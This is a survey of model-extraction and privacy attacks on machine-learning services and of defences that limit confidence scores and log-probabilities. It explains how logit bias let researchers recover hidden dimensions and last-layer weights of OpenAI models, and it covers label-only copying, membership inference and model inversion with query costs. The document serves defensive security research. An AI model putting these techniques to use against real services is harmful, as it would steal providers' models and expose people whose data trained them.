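More queries did not make up for coarser rounding. For a network with 80 inputs and 40 neurons, the attack used 12.2 million queries at 18 bits and 31.5 million at 16 bits, but the error rose from 35% to 68%. With coarser rounding, the attack has to cover longer distances, and eventually too few segments are long enough to cross the required number of steps without a bend. An edge search, which Noman and colleagues did not test, should work on shorter segments because two exactly located edges on the same segment are enough to calculate its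 slope.

Their report recommends 8 bits as a safe setting, but its preliminary result on a deeper network casts doubt on this. In a single trial on a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons each, the copy's error was about 12% at 32, 16 and 8 bits, and the attack failed only at 4 bits. All the networks were very small and trained on random data, so the limits may be different for networks in real use.

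### Exact copies from labels alone

Even if a service removes the scores and returns only labels, an attacker may still be able to copy a neural network exactly. In a ReLU network, the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds points on the boundary by comparing labels can learn about the neurons from how the boundary bends.

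*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) described the first attack that can in theory recover an equivalent network from labels alone. The attack takes several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed that label-only extraction is possible in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network.

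The attack does not always run in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that some neurons are almost always switched on. Because the attacker cannot see such a neuron switch, a single one can block the attack unless the attacker recovers its parameters another way. Ignoring the neuron makes the copy noticeably wrong, and finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks.

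Researchers continued to develop these methods in papers from August and September 2026, including *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Another, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, deals with convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, when the attacker does not know how the network is built.

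### Approximate copies of image classifiers

Most attackers don't need exact parameters, because they can send many images to a service and train their own network on the answers. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) compared several defences against this approach in *ModelGuard*. In the main attack, the attacker used 50,000 images from other public collections and knew what type of network the service used.

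The table shows the percentage accuracy of the original model and of the best copy under each defence. ModelGuard-S, one of the researchers' own defences, alters the scores.

| Task | Original | Exact scores | One decimal | Labels only | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 85.7 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| 200 kinds of bird | 82.2 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| 100 classes of small photographs | 75.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
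| 10 classes of small photographs | 93.7 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.4 |

Rounding the confidence scores to one decimal reduced the copy's accuracy by 0.5 to 5 points. Removing the scores reduced it by 1.7 to 18 points, with the largest effect on the bird task and the smallest on the task with ten classes.

The label-only attacker recovered some of the lost accuracy by sending several slightly altered versions of each image and averaging the labels. If the service labels eight of ten versions "sparrow" and two "finch", those proportions are a rough substitute for the missing confidence score. For birds, this raised the copy's accuracy from 49.1% to 53.3%.

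Removing scores hindered an attacker with few images much more. In another test, the attacker started with 1,000 photographs and generated variations on them. On the object task, the best copy was 63% accurate with exact scores, 55% with scores to one decimal place and 32% with labels only.

### Altering the scores

A service can also change its scores to mislead anyone who trains a model on them. For example, it might return 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The top label stays the same, so a customer who uses only the label doesn't notice.

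ModelGuard-W, one of two versions of Tang and colleagues' ModelGuard, chooses the most misleading scores within a set limit on the total change. On the object task, it reduced the accuracy of a simple copy from 83.0% to 56.0%. But accuracy was 80.8% when an adaptive attacker worked out which original scores could have produced each altered answer and trained the copy on their average. This may overstate the danger, because the researchers looked for possible originals close to the true scores, which a real attacker would not know. The same attack method produced the one-decimal results for objects and birds in the table. Copies trained directly on the rounded scores reached 79.5% for objects and 63.3% for birds.

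ModelGuard-S works more like rounding. For each class, it keeps a list of representative sets of scores. When a query arrives, it returns the first set on the list that is close enough to the true scores, or adds the true scores to the list if none is. Many different sets of true scores are therefore returned as the same set, and the attacker can't tell which one the model produced.

ModelGuard-S cannot give better protection than label-only release, because an attacker can ignore the altered scores and use the labels, which are still correct. This is true even though the table appears to show ModelGuard-S doing better on three of the four tasks. The advantage of ModelGuard-S is that customers still get approximate scores.

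Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) reached a similar limit with *ADS-C*, a defence they published in July 2026. The service uses a small private model to estimate which changes to its answers would most harm a network trained on them. It then applies as much of the change to each answer as it can without altering the top label. The table shows the resulting copies' accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Original | Copy from exact scores | Copy from altered scores | Copy from labels |
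|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes of small photographs | 71.2 | 47.3 | 30.0 | 47.0 |
| 10 classes of small photographs | 92.7 | 81.4 | 51.8 | 81.6 |

Copies trained on the altered scores did much worse than copies trained on the labels. An adaptive attacker would use the labels instead, and in these tests would lose almost nothing, because the original models were so confident that their exact scores were barely more informative than the labels. On the ten-class task, the typical top score was above 0.99999.

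In Tang and colleagues' experiments, exact scores gave the attacker a clear advantage. One likely reason is that their attacker sent images from other collections, which often did not fit any of the model's classes well. Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker sent the original model's training images, which a model tends to be most certain about. Removing or altering scores should therefore help most when the attacker doesn't have suitable images.

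A service has to return some wrong labels to affect an attacker who uses only labels. Ullah and Khojasteh tried applying the full change to about one input in ten, even if it altered the label. On the 100-class task, this lowered the accuracy of a label-only copy from 47.0% to 38.5%, but also lowered the service's accuracy for honest users by 6.4 points. On the ten-class task, accuracy fell by 8.5 points for the copy and 7.9 for honest users.

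### Giving the same answer to a repeated query

If a service adds fresh random noise to every answer, an attacker can send the same input many times and average the answers. Averaging 100 answers reduces the noise to a tenth of its original size. The change to an answer should therefore depend only on the input, so that repeating a query returns the same answer. ADS-C follows this rule even when it returns wrong labels, because it selects the affected inputs once and keeps that selection.

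ModelGuard-S's list of representative scores grows over time, so if it always returned the closest set on the list, a later addition could change the answer to an old query. Tang and colleagues tested this by sending 50,000 images twice. On the object task, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the two answers reduced the attacker's typical error on those images from 0.300 to 0.193. ModelGuard-S avoids the problem by returning the first set that is close enough and adding new sets only at the end of the list.

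Even with a fixed answer, an attacker can send slightly different versions of an input, as in the label-averaging attack. The operator has to restrict the number of queries to limit this.

### Limiting the number of queries

In October 2026, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü described *HE-OFT*, a system that combines a label-only interface with a query limit. It lets several organisations train and use a shared classifier without any of them seeing the finished model. Each organisation converts its input into 768 features with a public model, encrypts them and sends them to a server, which applies the shared part of the classifier without decrypting them.

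The shared part is linear, so if the system returned scores, an attacker could recover all its parameters from 769 answers by solving equations. Kanpak and colleagues therefore return only the label. An attacker then needs roughly 12,000 to 200,000 answers, or 16 to 260 times as many, to make a copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time. Returning only the label is slow in this system because the server has to find the highest score while the scores are encrypted. With four classes, a query takes 443 seconds on one processor core, compared with 2.6 seconds for a query that returns scores. An ordinary service works with unencrypted scores, so it doesn't have this delay.

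HE-OFT limits the number of queries each organisation can make, rather than adding errors to the labels. The limit is based on the number of queries that copying was found to take, which is three to five per parameter. Organisations can pool their answers, so the limit also has to account for how many might cooperate. If copying takes 12,300 queries and nine organisations might cooperate, each can make at most about 1,360.

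For a service with known customers, a query allowance has a clear advantage over altering answers because it can keep an attacker below the number of queries needed for a good copy, while every customer within the allowance gets unaltered answers. Altered scores don't stop an attacker who uses only labels, and wrong labels reduce accuracy for everyone. However, an allowance also restricts honest customers who need many predictions, and a large customer may need more queries than an attacker needs to copy the model.

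Allowances are much weaker on a public service, where an attacker can open many accounts. Tang and colleagues make this objection to defences that track how much each user has learned. Ullah and Khojasteh mention a campaign to copy Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic said the campaign used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges, an average of only about 670 per account.

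Removing confidence scores makes it harder to get around a query limit by using multiple accounts. If each account were allowed 1,000 queries, an attacker could copy HE-OFT's classifier from exact scores with a single account. With only labels, the attacker would need between 13 and 200 accounts to make a copy that agrees with the original about 90% of the time.

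## Limits on the log-probabilities that language models return

A language model writes text in tokens. Before each one, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more. These scores serve the same purpose as an image classifier's confidence scores, but there are far more of them. Most early language model services let customers see a few of these scores for each token of the answer.

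### Logits and log-probabilities

Researchers call the raw scores logits. To turn them into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, an operation called softmax. A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. The table shows the calculation for a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
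|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| Rome | 0 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

Each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, here 2.408. The gap between two log-probabilities is therefore the gap between the two logits.

Developers use log-probabilities to see which alternatives a model could have produced and how likely each was. Researchers also use them to classify text with a language model. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) describes the usual method, which adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate label and converts the totals back into probabilities. If three labels have totals of −1.2, −2.3 and −4.1, their probabilities are 72%, 24% and 4%, whereas a text answer would give only the first label.

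### How outputs reveal the hidden dimension

A model's logits are not independent. The model condenses the prompt into a list of hidden numbers, and the last layer calculates every logit as a weighted sum of those numbers. The length of the list, typically a few thousand, is the model's hidden dimension.

Suppose a model has two hidden numbers, a and b, and four tokens with the logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b. The third logit is the sum of the first two for every prompt. After someone collects two outputs that aren't multiples of each other, every later output is a weighted sum of those two. In the same way, the outputs of a model with 100,000 tokens and 4,096 hidden numbers can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions.

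Two groups published attacks based on this fact in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, sent random prompts to a model and counted how many of the outputs were independent. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count rose with each query until it reached 2,048, the model's hidden dimension. Small numerical errors make every output look independent, so the attacker has to calculate how much the outputs vary in each direction and look for a sharp drop.

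The estimates of hidden dimension were almost exact for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768. The researchers found that this was because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation recovers the weights of the last layer, except for an unknown mixing of the hidden numbers. Swapping a and b along with their weights would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so an outside observer could not detect the swap. After allowing for this mixing, Carlini and colleagues recovered weights with errors between 33 and 670 times smaller than those of a randomly initialised layer.

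### Recovering values the service does not show

These attacks need thousands of values from each output, but OpenAI's service returned only the five highest. Its logit bias option let customers block a word or make one more likely by adding a number of their choice to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. OpenAI accepted values from −100 to 100 for up to 300 tokens at a time.

An attacker can use logit bias to make the service return a log-probability for any token. Suppose the vocabulary above also contains "Oslo", with a logit of −6, and the service returns only the top two log-probabilities. The attacker adds 10 to Oslo's logit and receives −0.185 for Oslo and −2.185 for Paris. Oslo is now 2 above Paris, so without the bias it must be 8 below. Paris normally has a log-probability of −0.408, so Oslo's is −8.408, a probability of about 1 in 4,500.

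When a service returns five values, one serves as the reference and the other four each give information about a new token. Recovering the full output for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, had already described a slower method for services that return the top two probabilities. They wanted full outputs so that they could reconstruct hidden prompts.

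An attacker who wants to find only the hidden dimension needs slightly more tokens and prompts than the model has hidden numbers. For a model with 2,048 hidden numbers, this takes about 2,048 × 2,048 ÷ 4 queries, or roughly a million.

Carlini and colleagues also tested stricter interfaces. The table gives the average number of queries per logit and the precision of the recovered value.

| What the service allows | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
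|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, free choice of bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only, bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No log-probabilities, free choice of bias | 3.7 | 18.0 |

In the second case, the attacker lowers one token's logit by 1 and measures how much the top token's probability rises. For a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the top log-probability rises by only about 0.000006, so rounding to four decimals would usually hide the change.

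In the third case, the attacker sees only which token the model picks. With a bias of 7.9 on Oslo the answer is still Paris, but with 8.1 it becomes Oslo, so the gap between their logits is about 8. The same kind of edge search works against rounded scores, and the fastest version searches for several tokens at once. Removing log-probabilities but keeping logit bias makes the attack about 15 times as long but does not stop it. The search would work against rounded log-probabilities too if the attacker could adjust the bias finely.

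### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models and confirmed the hidden dimensions they found. The researchers did not run the full attack on the last layer of the three newer models, so those costs are estimates.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
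| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the figures for the last two. However, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the hidden dimension of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650 but settled on 4,096, reasoning that hidden dimensions are usually powers of two and that faulty outputs would have raised the result. That reasoning is shaky, since babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

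In a model with 7 billion weights, a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer has about 410 million weights, or 6% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, and no immediate practical harm from the theft of the last one. The attack mattered because it was the first to extract exact parameters from a large commercial language model, and because it used only options available to ordinary customers.

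### Closing the gap in 2024

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack, either to prevent it or to make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defences. A service could refuse requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. OpenAI had similarly stopped customers in 2023 from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt. A service could also replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still let customers block words but would not let an attacker raise a token's score.

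Other suggestions were harder to put into practice. Adding noise to the logits could stop the attack but might make the model less useful. Capping the number of biased queries for each prompt would keep an attacker from collecting enough values, but the service would have to track queries across all accounts. The researchers also showed how to disguise a model's size by adding small random components to its last layer. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024.

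Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on the high cost of attacks without log-probabilities, and argued that this protection was weaker than it looked. Once an attacker has mapped the space of a model's outputs, they can recover a new full output from only as many values as there are numbers in the model's hidden state. At five values per query, this takes about 800 queries instead of more than 20,000. The attacker can also share the map with others. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that would work if a service removed logit bias altogether.

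Plaud and colleagues (2026) show in *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias* that logit bias can still reveal whether a hidden probability exceeds a chosen threshold, with one query per example. For a question with only two possible answers, if 1.386 (the logarithm of 4) is added to the logit for "no", "yes" remains the more likely answer only if its original probability was above 80%. They use this test to audit whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the same information would help an attacker.

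### Inferring a model's number format

Even without logit bias, log-probabilities can reveal which number format a provider uses to run its model. These formats differ in precision. Near 1, numbers are spaced about 0.0000001 apart in the 32-bit format FP32, and about 0.008 apart in the 16-bit format BF16, which is cheaper to use. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows how to identify the format from a single reply.

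Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from each one, so the results no longer fall on the values that the logits' number format can represent. To identify the format, the attacker has to find that constant. In one example, the first three log-probabilities were −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806. Adding 3.137399 to each gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308593, all BF16 values to within rounding. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so the attacker can try each one as the first logit, calculate the constant it implies, and check whether the other 19 log-probabilities also give BF16 values when that constant is added. A wrong format is very unlikely to fit all 20.

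Zhang and colleagues sent 100 prompts to each of several commercial models and concluded that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 for their logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. For each model, at least 97% of the prompts indicated the same format, but the researchers could not check the results with the providers. In a test on a model with known formats, the method was reliable except for two similar 8-bit formats, which it confused 11% of the time. The method identifies only the format of the logits, and a provider may use other formats elsewhere in the model.

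Random noise defeats this method completely. Rounding is less dependable because the gaps between adjacent BF16 values grow with the size of the number. Rounding to two decimals would hide the gaps between logits near 1, but not the gaps of 0.125 between logits from 16 to 32.

Knowing the format is of little use to an attacker, but it may help customers detect when a provider has quietly switched to a cheaper, less precise version of its model.

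### What providers return in late 2026

The main providers have now withdrawn log-probabilities from most of their strongest models.

| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | not available |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning turned off |
| Google: Gemini 3.x | not available |
| Anthropic: Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | requests ignored |

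OpenAI's rule depends on reasoning, the hidden working that a model does before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". The models in the first row do not accept that setting, and OpenAI confirms in its reasoning guide that both GPT-6.2 models reject it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* also lists logit bias among the options that the service ignores.

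Google's policy has changed more abruptly. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced support for log-probabilities on Google's cloud service in July 2025, more than a year after the attacks on last layers. In 2026 a developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's forum why log-probabilities had disappeared. The reply was that the service was working as intended and that 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities.

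Neither OpenAI's guides nor the reply on Google's forum gives security as the reason for dropping log-probabilities. Providers may have dropped them partly because they had become less useful. When a model reasons first, that reasoning may determine the answer before the first visible token is written, in which case the answer's log-probabilities would show little of the earlier uncertainty.

### Who loses when log-probabilities disappear

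Developers who built classifiers on log-probabilities have complained most directly. One wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests from a classifier had worked until that day and now returned an error. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, another described repeatedly gaining and losing access over almost a year as Google changed its interfaces.

OpenAI's customers report similar problems. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had used log-probabilities to judge how confident a model was in answers based on retrieved documents, but could no longer do so after moving to gpt-5-mini. Partial support also causes problems. According to the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, log-probabilities came back empty when a developer required the model to answer in a fixed format, which programs need to read classification labels.

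These limits also mean that outside researchers need more queries. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) calculates how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data. A researcher who has log-probabilities can feed in the passage once and add up the values for its tokens, but one who lacks them has to sample answers and count the matches. If the passage has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would take 10,000 samples on average to see it once.

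Limiting log-probabilities also takes away a cheap way for customers to check that a provider has not changed its model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) requested a single token at regular intervals and compared the average log-probabilities. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. Finlayson and colleagues objected to new restrictions in 2024, arguing that outside checks build trust in providers and that a competitor who learns a model's hidden dimension cannot use it to build a better model.

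### Copying a model from its text

Limiting log-probabilities cannot stop someone from collecting a model's answers and training another model on them, a practice researchers call distillation. Language models learn from ordinary text by predicting the next token, so the answers can be used directly as training data. The copy would learn more from each token with log-probabilities, because they also show the alternatives, but the copier can compensate by collecting more text.

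A text answer is in effect a long series of labels. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, so an answer of 500 tokens can carry up to about 8,300 bits. Real text carries much less because many tokens are predictable, but a service cannot round text as it can round a score without spoiling the answer.

The campaign to copy Claude involved 16 million exchanges. If the answers averaged 500 tokens, it would have collected 8 billion tokens of text. These figures show how much effort copiers will put into collecting answers, but they don't measure how good the resulting copies were.

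A provider can still withhold some of the text. OpenAI does not return its models' raw reasoning, and developers who need to carry it from one request to the next receive it in encrypted form. A copier can then train on the final answers but not on the reasoning. Customers must be able to read the answers, so any further protection depends on limiting queries and detecting groups of accounts that work together.

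## Confidence limits against membership inference, model inversion and evasion

Copying a model requires answers for many different inputs, whereas membership inference, evasion and model inversion (reconstructing data that the service does not reveal) each concern a single record or image. Confidence scores help attackers with all three because they show how close the model is to changing its answer. Without scores, an attacker can often estimate this by varying the input until the label changes, but that takes more queries.

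### The confidence gap

A model is usually more confident about the records it learned from than about similar records it has never seen. The main cause is overfitting, where the model has partly memorised its training data instead of learning general patterns.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models (2016)* describes an attack that exploits this gap. The attacker trains several surrogate models on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records each surrogate has seen, they can train another classifier to recognise the scores that models give to records from their training data, then apply it to the real model's answers.

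The researchers tested the attack on models they had trained on shopping records through Google's service. One model, which sorted shoppers into 100 classes, was 99.9% accurate on its training data but 65.9% accurate on new data. Of the records the attack identified as training records, 93.5% were. When the model had only two classes, its accuracy was almost the same on training data and new data, and the attack did no better than guessing.

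They also tested several score limits on models with 100 classes. The table shows how often the attack correctly judged whether a record was in the training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the service returns | Shopping records | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, unrounded | 92% | 83% |
| All scores, three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| All scores, one decimal | 89% | 81% |
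| Top class and its score | 89% | 82% |
| Top class only | 66% | 73% |

Rounding the scores did little because training records scored so much higher than other records. If a model typically gives training records a score of 0.99 and other records 0.6, one decimal place is enough to tell them apart.

Removing the scores helped much more, but the attack still beat guessing because the model labels its training records more accurately than new ones. An attacker can assume that every correctly classified record was in the training data. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack. On equal numbers of training and new records, its accuracy is 1/2 + (a − b)/2, where a is the model's accuracy on training data and b its accuracy on new data. For a model that is right about all its training records and 66% of new ones, the formula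 gives 67%, close to the 66% in the table.

### MemGuard's altered scores

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) is designed to hide the gap while still returning useful scores. The service trains its own membership classifier, as an attacker would. For each query, it looks for a small change to the scores that would make this classifier rate membership and non-membership as equally likely, in the hope that the change will also work against the attacker's classifier. The change never alters the top label, because Jia and colleagues thought even a 1% loss of accuracy might be intolerable in finance or healthcare.

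The service also has a budget for the average total change, found by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the scores. If the true scores are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 and the misleading ones are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the total change is 0.60. With a budget of 0.30, the service could return the misleading scores at most half the time and would otherwise return the true ones. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a larger budget made every attack they tried less accurate.

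### Estimating confidence from labels

Choquette-Choo and colleagues defeated MemGuard by ignoring the confidence scores. They measured how much they had to change a record before the model labelled it differently, because training records tend to lie further from the boundary between classes.

For logistic regression, this distance contains the same information as the score. The example model in the section on copying had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. For the input (1, 0), z is 1.5 and the confidence score is 0.818. The distance to the boundary is z divided by √(2² + 1²), or 0.67. An attacker who can measure this distance for several inputs can rank them by confidence without seeing any scores. Neural networks have no exact formula relating distance to confidence, but the two are related closely enough for the attack to work.

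The researchers measured the distance either by searching for the smallest change that alters the label or by adding random noise to many copies of the record and counting how many kept the correct label. The table shows the accuracy of the attacks in per cent. The label-only attack used the search on handwritten digits and 10,000 noisy copies per record on the other datasets.

| Data | Gap attack | Exact scores | MemGuard's scores | Labels only |
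|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Hospital stays | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Locations visited | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Census incomes | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 57.8 |

MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to 50.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, but had no effect on the label-only attack. Scores always reveal the label too, so a competent attacker who sees them should do at least as well as the gap attack. The 50.0% was therefore a reason to doubt that the score-based attack was a fair test. Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain that MemGuard had looked effective because its designers tested it against attacks tuned on undefended models.

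On a set of small photographs, the search needed about 2,500 queries per image, which cost about 25 cents, to match the best score-based attack. With fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks were still four percentage points more accurate than the gap attack. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures (2020)* also used the distance to the boundary, and its attacks sometimes did better than earlier ones that used scores.

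### Query costs in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks need far fewer queries per record, though most require more preparation. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes a photograph into a plain white image, usually in 30 steps, instead of searching in every direction for the nearest boundary. The attacker counts how many steps it takes for the label to change, then repeats the count on 256 surrogate models that were not trained on the photograph. If the real model keeps the label for more steps than nearly all the surrogates, the photograph was probably in its training data.

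With 30 to 50 queries per image, this method found 1.6% to 2.9% of the training images while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 other images. The best earlier label-only attack found at most 0.34% at the same error rate. The method misses most training images, but the images it flags are usually training images, provided that these are not rare among the images tested. These results came from heavily overfitted models. When Li and colleagues attacked two models whose accuracy was only seven or eight percentage points higher on training data than on new data, the method found 0.16% and 0.68% of the training images.

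The table compares the costs of several attacks.

| Attack | Queries per record | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Choquette-Choo and colleagues, search | about 2,500 | a surrogate model |
| Li and colleagues | 5 to 50 | 256 surrogates and, optionally, 20,000 queries |
| Peng, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO* | 1 | several surrogates trained on 25,000 images |
| Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime* | 0 | up to 1 million queries to copy the model |
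| Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA* | 1, with an explanation | 30 to 100 queries on records whose status the attacker knows |

Peng and colleagues use their surrogates to alter each image by an amount that should change the label only if the image was not in the training data, so one answer per image is enough. Oksuz and colleagues use the model's labels to train a copy, then test records on the copy. With a million queries, their attack on a copy of a shopping model was 85.0% accurate, compared with 84.9% on the original. With 100,000 queries, it was 68.0% accurate. They estimate that the older label-only attack needs about 10,000 queries per record, so copying the model takes fewer queries when testing more than about 100 records.

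*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference (2026)* rates attacks by the total resources they need, including any models the attacker has to train. It classes an attack that needs two or more extra models as resource-intensive, however few queries it makes. Li and colleagues' attack is in this class because it uses 256 surrogate models. It sends few queries to the service, where the operator might notice them, but takes a lot of private computation. The attacker can reuse the surrogates for every record that was not in their training data.

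Hamdache and colleagues avoid both surrogates and a long search by using the explanations that some services return with a decision. These explanations show a similar input that would have received a different answer, such as the same loan application with a higher income. The difference between the two inputs gives the attacker an estimate of the distance to the boundary. With one kind of explanation, the attack was 95.0% accurate on shopping records, 82.0% on hospital stays and 80.2% on locations visited, but no better than guessing on census incomes, where the model had hardly overfitted. An operator who removes confidence scores but returns these explanations may therefore gain little protection. The operator may also be unable to remove the explanations, because US law requires reasons for some credit decisions and EU law requires explanations for some high-risk AI systems.

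A service can also use a defence called LDL, which averages the scores of several inputs close to the one submitted and returns the top class of the average. In Li and colleagues' tests, LDL reduced the share of training images that their attack found from 1.56% to 0.54%. The attack counts large steps, so a slight blurring of the boundary between classes changes the count by only a few steps.

### Model inversion

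In one form of model inversion, the attacker knows most of a person's record and the model's answer for it, and uses them to work out a missing value. Suppose the example model has given someone a score of 0.817574, and the attacker knows that the first feature is 1 but not that the second is 0. The attacker can submit records with different values for the second feature and see which ones get the same score.

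| Answer the attacker has | Possible values of the second feature |
|---|---|
| 0.817574 | 0.000 |
| 0.82 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| 0.8 | −0.23 to 0.40 |
| Label only | anything below 1.5 |

Rounding is more effective here than against most other attacks, because the attacker has only one answer for the hidden record and cannot alter that record to find where the rounded score changes. But if the missing value can only be 0 or 1, such as whether someone has an illness, even a score rounded to one decimal place reveals it. The two possible scores would be 0.8 and 0.6, which a label alone would not distinguish.

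In another form of model inversion, the attacker reconstructs a typical example of a class, such as the face that a recognition system associates with a name. The attacker uses a method called hill climbing, which means submitting an image, changing it slightly, keeping any change that raises the confidence score for that name, and repeating. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, testing every pixel separately takes 10,001 queries per round, one for each pixel and one for the unchanged image.

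Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) report in *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* that Fredrikson and colleagues, who developed early inversion attacks, suggested reducing the precision of a model's answers as a defence. If changing one pixel of an image raises the score from 0.3012 to 0.3015, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.30 both times. The attacker can respond by changing many pixels at once, or by first adjusting the image until a small change is enough to alter the rounded score.

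An attacker can also hill climb using labels alone. Once they have an image that the service labels with the right name, they can send random variations of it and move away from those that lose the label. When all the variations keep the label, the attacker tries larger ones. This leads towards images far from the boundary, about which the model is usually more confident. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a security nonprofit, estimates that model inversion takes thousands of queries if the attacker knows nothing about the model, and about a tenth as many if they know it fully.

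Zhou and colleagues consider an attacker who sends their own photographs to the classifier, collects the full list of scores for each, and trains a network to reconstruct a photograph from its scores. The network can then reconstruct someone else's photograph if the attacker obtains the scores for it. Returning only the person's name, without scores, would stop this, because the network would have to produce the same picture for every photograph of that person.

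Zhou and colleagues' own defence still returns scores but alters them to spoil the attacker's training data. They found that small changes to the scores made reconstruction much harder. Because the top label stays the same, the defence would not affect hill-climbing attacks that use only labels.

### Evasion and gradient masking

An evasion attacker looks for the small change to an input that most weakens the correct prediction. As with poisoning, the gradient gives the direction of this change, and the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one estimate takes 3,073 queries, one for the original photograph and one for each changed value.

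In the example model, raising the second feature of the input (1, 0) from 0 to 0.01 lowers the score from 0.8176 to 0.8161. Rounded to two decimals, both scores are 0.82, so the change appears to have no effect. Raising the feature to 0.1 instead lowers the displayed score to 0.80, which again shows the attacker which way to change the feature.

If the service returns only labels, the attacker can follow the boundary between classes. Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as a picture of something else. It moves this image towards the original in small, partly random steps, keeping a step only if the label still differs from the original's. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, put the number of queries needed at 10,000 or more, each depending on earlier answers.

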